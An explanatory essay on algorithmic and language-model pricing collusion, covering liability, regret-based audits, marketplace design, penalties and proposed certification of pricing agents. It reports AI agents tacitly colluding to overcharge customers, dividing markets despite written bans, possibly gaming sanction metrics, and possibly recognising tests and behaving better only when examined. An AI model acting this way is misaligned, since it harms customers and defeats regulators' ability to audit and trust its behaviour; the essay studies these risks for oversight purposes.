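The European Commission is also investigating several suspected cartels that involve algorithmic pricing, a senior official said in July 2025. Its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors compare an algorithm to an employee or outside consultant who works under a firm's direction. A firm that takes part in illegal pricing therefore can't escape liability by arguing that software chose the prices. The comparison doesn't settle whether pricing by two programs that never communicated is illegal.

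### Whether learned coordination should count as an agreement

People who want stricter rules argue that software has removed the practical obstacles that used to limit collusion. The Third Circuit observed that cartels once struggled to communicate and to monitor their members, and that algorithms can now do both. It is also easier to tell a firm what to do differently. A judge cannot order a shopkeeper to forget how her neighbour reacts to price cuts, but could order a firm to remove past prices from a program's inputs. When Calvano and colleagues ran their programs without memory, most of the extra profit disappeared.

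Opponents worry that firms will be punished for choosing good software. In a brief to the Third Circuit, the International Center for Law & Economics asked whether petrol stations that use the same formula in a spreadsheet would be breaking the law. The court accepted the warning but thought that pooled private data made its case different. The Ninth Circuit said that a firm barred from using its competitors' supplier might have to settle for a worse one, which could weaken competition. The Third Circuit also cites work by Miklós-Thal and Tucker, who found that better forecasting doesn't always help sellers coordinate, because it can make undercutting more tempting when customers are willing to pay high prices.

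A ban based on price alone would be too broad. It would cover the market described earlier with one fast and one slow seller, where both prices end slightly above the competitive level even though neither seller threatens the other. The slow seller could not easily comply, because the right price for it depends on its competitor's software.

A ban on punishment is closer to what economists mean by collusion, but the punishment is a price cut, which customers like. A program that answers a competitor's price cut with its own may be competing for customers or defending a high price. A court that could run the software might distinguish the two by forcing a price cut, as Tran and Yu did, but firms would need to know in advance which responses were allowed. Collusion also remains easier to produce in simulations than to find in real markets. For now, a general ban would certainly burden firms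 that use ordinary pricing software, in order to prevent harm of unknown size.

### Who should answer for an unintended price

The firm that deploys an agent is the obvious party to penalise, because it chooses the objective, keeps the extra profit and can switch the agent off. In the two-firm market, each seller earns an extra 100 a day at the monopoly price. If authorities caught one case in five, the penalty would have to exceed 500 for each day of high prices to give a seller a financial reason to prevent them. But a firm may be unable to tell from its own sales that anything is wrong, and its agent's price depends partly on a competitor's agent that it cannot inspect.

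Liability could instead depend on what the firm knew or should have checked. A shop that bought a pricing program in good faith would not be liable for the first months of unexpectedly high prices. It would have to act if it found that the program was deterring price cuts, and it could not avoid this duty by refusing to look. Regulators took a similar approach to trading firms when they penalised Knight and Citigroup for poor controls rather than for the mistakes themselves. The weakness is that the firm would profit from the fault it is supposed to look for.

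A vendor is better placed when many competitors use its product, because it knows who they are, what data the program combines and what the default settings do. Most petrol stations seem to leave those settings alone. AB 325 covers anyone who distributes a common pricing algorithm, and the RealPage settlement likewise puts most of the duties on the vendor. Putting duties on the vendor works less well for general-purpose language models. A company that supplies a model may not know that two of its customers sell the same goods, and Fish and colleagues showed that a few words in the customers' instructions can change the price.

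Language-model agents could also create something that looks like an ordinary agreement. If the agents of two real shops exchanged emails like those in Vending-Bench Arena and then charged the suggested prices, there would be a written offer and conduct that followed it, even if neither owner knew. The law firm's article on Mondaq describes the agreement required in Britain as a meeting of human minds, so the owners might not be liable. But an agent's order for 200 cans of drink would normally oblige its owner to pay, and it would be odd if the same agent could not also commit the shop to a price-fixing agreement.

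If separately built agents overcharge customers without ever communicating, and their owners have no reason to suspect it, it may be right to blame nobody. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) could still use a market investigation to change how the sellers set prices, without finding anyone at fault. But it would first have to notice the problem, and the investigation would not refund customers.

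## Testing pricing agents and designing markets to restrain them

A competition authority has to detect prices that were raised without an agreement before it can correct them. High prices alone are weak evidence of this, because they may reflect high costs or strong demand. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes checking each seller's own records for profit it passed up. A competing seller should already be charging close to the most profitable price, given what its rivals charge. If it could have earned much more by charging less, something other than costs or demand is keeping its price up.

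### The regret test

Computer scientists call this missed profit regret. Suppose each unit costs the seller *c*, and it would sell *x*ₜ(*p*) units at price *p* in round *t*. Its profit is then *u*ₜ(*p*) = (*p* − *c*)*x*ₜ(*p*). The simplest version of regret compares the prices it charged, *p*ₜ, with the best single price over all *T* rounds:

$$R_{\text{simple}} = \max_{p}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[u_t(p) - u_t(p_t)\right]$$

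Hartline, Long and Zhang use a stronger version, calibrated regret, which allows a different replacement for each price the seller charged:

$$R = \max_{\sigma}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[u_t(\sigma(p_t)) - u_t(p_t)\right]$$

Here σ is a list of replacements, such as "60 whenever the seller charged 70, and no change when it charged 50".

The two versions can give different results in the earlier two-firm market, where each firm's cost is 40 per unit and it sells 100 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. Suppose the rival charges 70 for three days, and the firm can charge 50, 60 or 70. Demand is weak on the third day, so at any price the firm would sell 50 fewer units than usual, or none if it usually sells fewer than 50. The firm charges 70 on the first two days and 50 on the third.

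| Day | Price charged | Profit at 50 | Profit at 60 | Profit at 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 700 | 1,000 | 900 |
| 2 | 70 | 700 | 1,000 | 900 |
| 3 | 50 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1,600 | 2,000 | 1,800 |

The firm earns 900 + 900 + 200 = 2,000. The best single price, 60, would also have earned 2,000, so its simple regret is zero. But if it had charged 60 on the first two days and kept 50 on the third, it would have earned 2,200. Its calibrated regret is 200/3, or about 67 a day. Simple regret does not detect the overcharging because the firm made up for it with a well-timed price cut.

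Hartline, Long and Zhang give a similar example. A seller that can recognise buyers with low budgets charges them 0.30 and charges everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. It could not have earned more by charging every buyer the same price, but it could have by lowering the 0.66 price to 0.60.

Both versions hold the rival's prices fixed, so a price cut counts as missed profit even if it would have started a price war. In the typical case from Calvano and colleagues' experiments, a price cut earned a program an extra 0.03 before the punishment began, so the program's regret is at least 0.03 a round. A program that has overlooked a profitable cut also has regret, so the auditor does not have to work out why the program didn't cut its price.

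### What the auditor needs

For each round, the auditor needs the price the program charged, the number of units it sold, and the probability with which it would have chosen each possible price. The auditor doesn't need rivals' prices because the seller's own random price tests show how much it would have sold at other prices. If the program charges 60 with a probability of 0.1 and sells 50 units, the auditor records 50/0.1 = 500 units for that round. In rounds when the program charges a different price, the auditor records zero for 60. Over many rounds, the average is about 50.

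The auditor never looks at the code, which for a neural network would show little about its behaviour. If the auditor ran the program in a simulation, its owner could hide collusive behaviour from the test, much as Volkswagen's cars hid their real emissions. The owner's intentions don't matter either, because they don't change the missed profit. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, accept the odd consequence that a seller who tosses a coin to choose between a collusive program and a competitive one passes the audit if the competitive one comes up.

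The 2024 test required the program to have some chance of choosing each price in every round. Many shops would refuse to do this, for instance because they charge 2.99 and never 3.00. The 2025 version drops this requirement. Instead, the auditor assumes that prices the seller never tried would have produced the highest sales consistent with the records, so gaps in the data count against the seller.

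The test needs a great deal of data. For the 2024 version, the number of rounds that guarantees a reliable result is

$$T = 2\ln\!\left(\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\right)\left(\frac{k\,\bar{p}}{\varepsilon}\right)^{2}\left(\frac{1}{\pi}+1\right)^{2}$$

where *k* is the number of possible prices, *p̄* the highest price, ε the margin of error, α the accepted chance of a wrong result, and π the smallest probability the program gives to any price. Take ten prices, a 5 percent chance of error and a margin of 1 percent of the highest price. If the program tries each price at least 1 percent of the time, the formula gives about 170 billion rounds. Even if it always chose at random, the figure would be 2 billion. A much wider margin would miss the 0.03 in the example from Calvano and colleagues, which is only about 1.5 percent of the highest price in that market.

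The formula gives the amount of data needed in the worst case, so a practical test might need far less. Hartline, Wang and Zhang still think their method suits online markets with very frequent sales. By comparison, a landlord with 300 flats on one-year leases signs only about 300 leases a year.

### Unknown costs and false alarms

The auditor also has to know roughly what the product costs the seller. Suppose both firms in the two-firm market charge 70 and can choose any price. If a firm's cost is 40, it could have earned 112.5 more by charging 62.5. If its cost is 55, 70 is its most profitable price and its regret is zero. The test gives sellers the benefit of the doubt by using whichever plausible cost makes their regret smallest.

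Hartline, Wang and Zhang tried this on Q-learning programs that had settled at high prices. The programs had high regret when the auditor had a close estimate of their costs, but low regret when the range of plausible costs extended far above the true one. The researchers suggest investigating which costs are reasonable in each market, and perhaps making vendors record the cost that each seller enters. An owner could still tell its agent to treat a cost of 40 as 43, as in the earlier example of strategic delegation, so the auditor would have to compare the record with the firm's invoices.

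Some sellers would fail the test without overcharging anyone. The shop that charged 55 instead of 70 to keep its regular customers gave up 225 a day in measured profit, which counts as regret. An auditor worried only about high prices could avoid this by checking only whether lower prices would have earned more. Hand-written repricing rules are a harder case because they don't maximise anything. Hartline, Wang and Zhang argue that a profit-seeking seller has little reason to use such software when better methods are available. But simple tools are common, and a strict test would force many small sellers to replace them.

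### High prices with a rival that fails the test

A seller can pass the test while its customers pay more than the competitive price. This objection comes from *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), by Arunachaleswaran and co-authors, which examines high prices that no threat sustains. According to Hartline, Wang and Zhang, such prices can last even when one seller's calibrated regret falls to zero.

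In the earlier market with one fast seller and one slow one, for example, the fast seller has no regret because its price of about 60.4 is its most profitable reply to the slow seller's 61.4. Yet both prices are above the competitive price of 60.

Hartline, Wang and Zhang reply that the other seller would fail the test. Against a price of 60.4, the slow seller would have earned most by charging about 60.1, so it does have regret. They add that if both sellers are free of calibrated regret, their prices cannot remain supracompetitive. The simple version of the test does not rule this out. They constructed a market in which both sellers pass it, charge high prices in a fixed share of rounds and earn more than they would by competing.

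The reply holds only if the authority tests every seller in the market. A vendor could not show from one customer's records that buyers were paying a competitive price. The slow seller's regret is also tiny, about 3.6 on a daily profit of 804, so it would pass any test with a realistic margin of error. If the auditor did catch it, the authority would be penalising a shop that changes its prices once a week and makes no threats. The test is better at finding large overcharges than at guaranteeing competitive prices.

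### Marketplaces that reward price cuts

An online marketplace can change sellers' incentives because it decides which offers buyers see first. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studies rules that steer buyers towards sellers who cut their prices.

In the market of Calvano and colleagues, a seller at the monopoly price gains at most 0.074 in one round by undercutting its rival. If the marketplace showed buyers only the cheaper offer, the seller could gain 0.21 by charging about 1.80. But this rule also makes retaliation harsher, because a price war would drive prices down to cost, and one round at cost would eliminate the seller's usual profit of 0.338. The threat of a price war could therefore still keep prices high.

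The marketplace could let the first seller to cut its price keep the prominent position for a while, provided it didn't raise its price again. Its rival could then no longer punish it by undercutting. In simulations with Q-learning programs, Johnson and co-authors likewise found that the marketplace may have to consider sellers' past behaviour to bring prices down.

Too much pressure to undercut can also bankrupt firms, as it did in the simulations of Karten and colleagues. The instruction to stay above cost failed when customers compared five prices, but worked much better when each customer saw only one. In that case, giving the instruction to three of the five firms kept bankruptcies at 20 percent or less for all three models tested.

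Another option is to require sellers to use learning methods that estimate what other prices would have earned, like the one that lowered the price in the market of sixty buyers. Some of these methods work even if the seller doesn't know its demand in advance. Hartline, Long and Zhang cite methods by Blum and Mansour and by Stoltz that use only the seller's own prices and sales to reduce expected calibrated regret towards zero, whatever rivals do. However, sellers whose programs already keep prices high have no reason to switch, and in the two-firm market each would lose 100 a day by doing so.

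### Warnings and penalties for language models

The easiest way to restrain language-model pricing agents is to tell them not to collude. Garra compared a warning in the prompt with two stronger measures, using Fish and colleagues' profit and undercutting prompts.

In the warning arrangement, agents were told that the market was monitored. In the penalty arrangement, the simulation subtracted expected damages from the profit each agent saw. Expected damages were the seller's accumulated overcharge multiplied by a probability of detection that depended on how high prices were. The agents did not know about this rule. In the last arrangement, an extra seller charged random prices around the old competitive price of 1.47.

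| Measure | Price with profit prompt | Price with undercutting prompt | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.47 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.47 |
| Hidden penalty | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| Extra seller | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.38 |

The penalty brought prices close to the competitive level, although it took less than 5 percent of gross profit on average in the last 50 rounds. Garra ran each combination only seven times with a single model, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. The penalty also relied on the competitive and monopoly prices, which a real authority would have to estimate. The extra seller had the largest effect, but part of that effect came from ordinary competition, and in a real market someone would have to supply goods at those random prices.

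In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested published rules with automatic sanctions. Two firms run by language models chose how much to make of each of two products, and could avoid competing by each leaving one product to the other. The researchers ran 90 simulations with no rules, 90 with a ban on collusion written in the prompt, and 90 with the enforced rules.

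Under the enforced rules, a simple program checked the firms' output for suspicious patterns, such as one firm dominating a product. It first issued a warning, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 percent of the round's profit, and finally a suspension. Each firm received a notice of its status every round and could regain good standing. The researchers scored market division from 0 (none) to 4 (severe).

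| Rules | Average score | Runs with severe division |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 50% |
| Written ban | 3.0 | 44% |
| Published rules with sanctions | 1.8 | 6% |

The written ban made little difference overall, and two firms run by GPT-5 Mini divided the market more with the ban than without it. The enforced rules reduced the score for all six combinations of models. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines, so the rules did not work by threat alone.

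The score uses the same measures of concentration and specialisation that triggered the sanctions, so the agents may have learned to improve it by making a more even mix of products without competing much harder. Total profit fell by 16 percent, which suggests some real change, but the fines account for part of the fall. The limits were also fairly loose. One condition for relief was a concentration index of 0.65 or less, which a firm could meet while making 77 percent of a product.

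Enforcement can also fail. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes pricing experiments with a small DeepSeek model that reasons in writing before it answers. When told to maximise profit, the model charged an average price of 1.67 and had a profit-gain index of 0.44. When another copy of the model acted as a warden and imposed fines, usually a few percent of profit, the price fell only to 1.64 and the index to 0.39. Garra's penalty was similarly small but worked better, possibly because it followed a fixed formula tied to the overcharge, though the models also differed.

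Instructing the DeepSeek model to avoid collusion lowered the index to 0.19 and reduced sellers' earnings, but it also raised the average price customers paid to 1.90. The paper reports that such instructions worked better with GPT-5.4, so instructions alone may become more useful as models improve.

In the simulated coffee trade, by contrast, one sentence banning fraud was enough to stop sales at inflated prices. An agent can probably recognise that selling at 60 times the market price is fraud. A price of 1.90 is harder to recognise as collusion, because high costs could also justify it.

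### Certifying agents before they set prices

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes that reasoning agents should have to pass a behavioural test before they make decisions that affect markets. It found that an agent's written reasoning did not reliably show whether the agent was colluding, so the proposal relies on prices and profits in simulated markets.

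To pass, an agent would have to price near the competitive level. A low profit would not be enough, because the DeepSeek model that avoided collusion by charging 1.90 would pass a test based on profit alone. The agent would face a range of rivals, including copies of itself and programs known to collude or compete. The examiners would keep the tests off the public internet and replace them often. Changing the agent's instructions or retraining its model would void the certificate.

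The paper also describes a way to make an agent pass. Adding a fixed pattern to the DeepSeek model's internal activity while it generated text lowered the average price to 1.49 and the index to 0.01. The method also worked at other price scales and with larger models from another family. But subtracting the pattern instead raised the index to 0.78, so a firm could easily undo or reverse the change after certification.

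The paper defends a ban on uncertified agents against the objection critics could raise that simulated markets are too simple to justify one. It argues that real markets have features, such as stable competitors and predictable seasons, that make collusion easier. Real markets also have unpredictable demand and sellers that come and go, both of which weakened collusion in the simulations of Calvano and colleagues. The paper also argues that software should not be allowed to avoid price wars just because people may lawfully do so in the same way. Its reason is that this is legal for people because they find it difficult to sustain without communicating, a difficulty that software may not have.

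A certificate could also mislead if agents recognise the test and behave better than they would in a real shop. The paper suggests checking the model's internal activity for signs that it recognises the test, but does not show that this would work reliably for pricing agents.

### Who would run the checks

Computing costs are unlikely to be the main obstacle to certification. Garra's experiments, which included at least 84 pricing runs of 300 rounds each, cost roughly $100 in fees. Examiners would spend more on building realistic markets and keeping the tests secret. Vendors could pay to certify their default settings, which would cover the many customers who never change them. A shop that rewrote its agent's instructions would need a new test, because a few words can change prices enough to justify one.

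The burden of regret tests would fall mainly on sellers, who would have to keep detailed records and set some prices at random. The authority or an independent auditor would do the calculations. Large online sellers could probably manage this, but most landlords and small shops could not collect enough data. Even a petrol station that changed its price ten times a day would produce only 3,650 prices a year. Lawmakers would also have to make passing the test a separate legal duty, because missed profit does not prove that sellers agreed on prices.

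Marketplaces are well placed to test the sellers on their sites because they hold records of every price and sale. Hartline, Long and Zhang suggest that companies such as Airbnb and eBay might want to recommend only pricing software that passes these tests. But a marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale may gain from higher prices, and Amazon also competes with the sellers it hosts. An authority that relied on marketplaces to run the tests would need access to their data to check the results.
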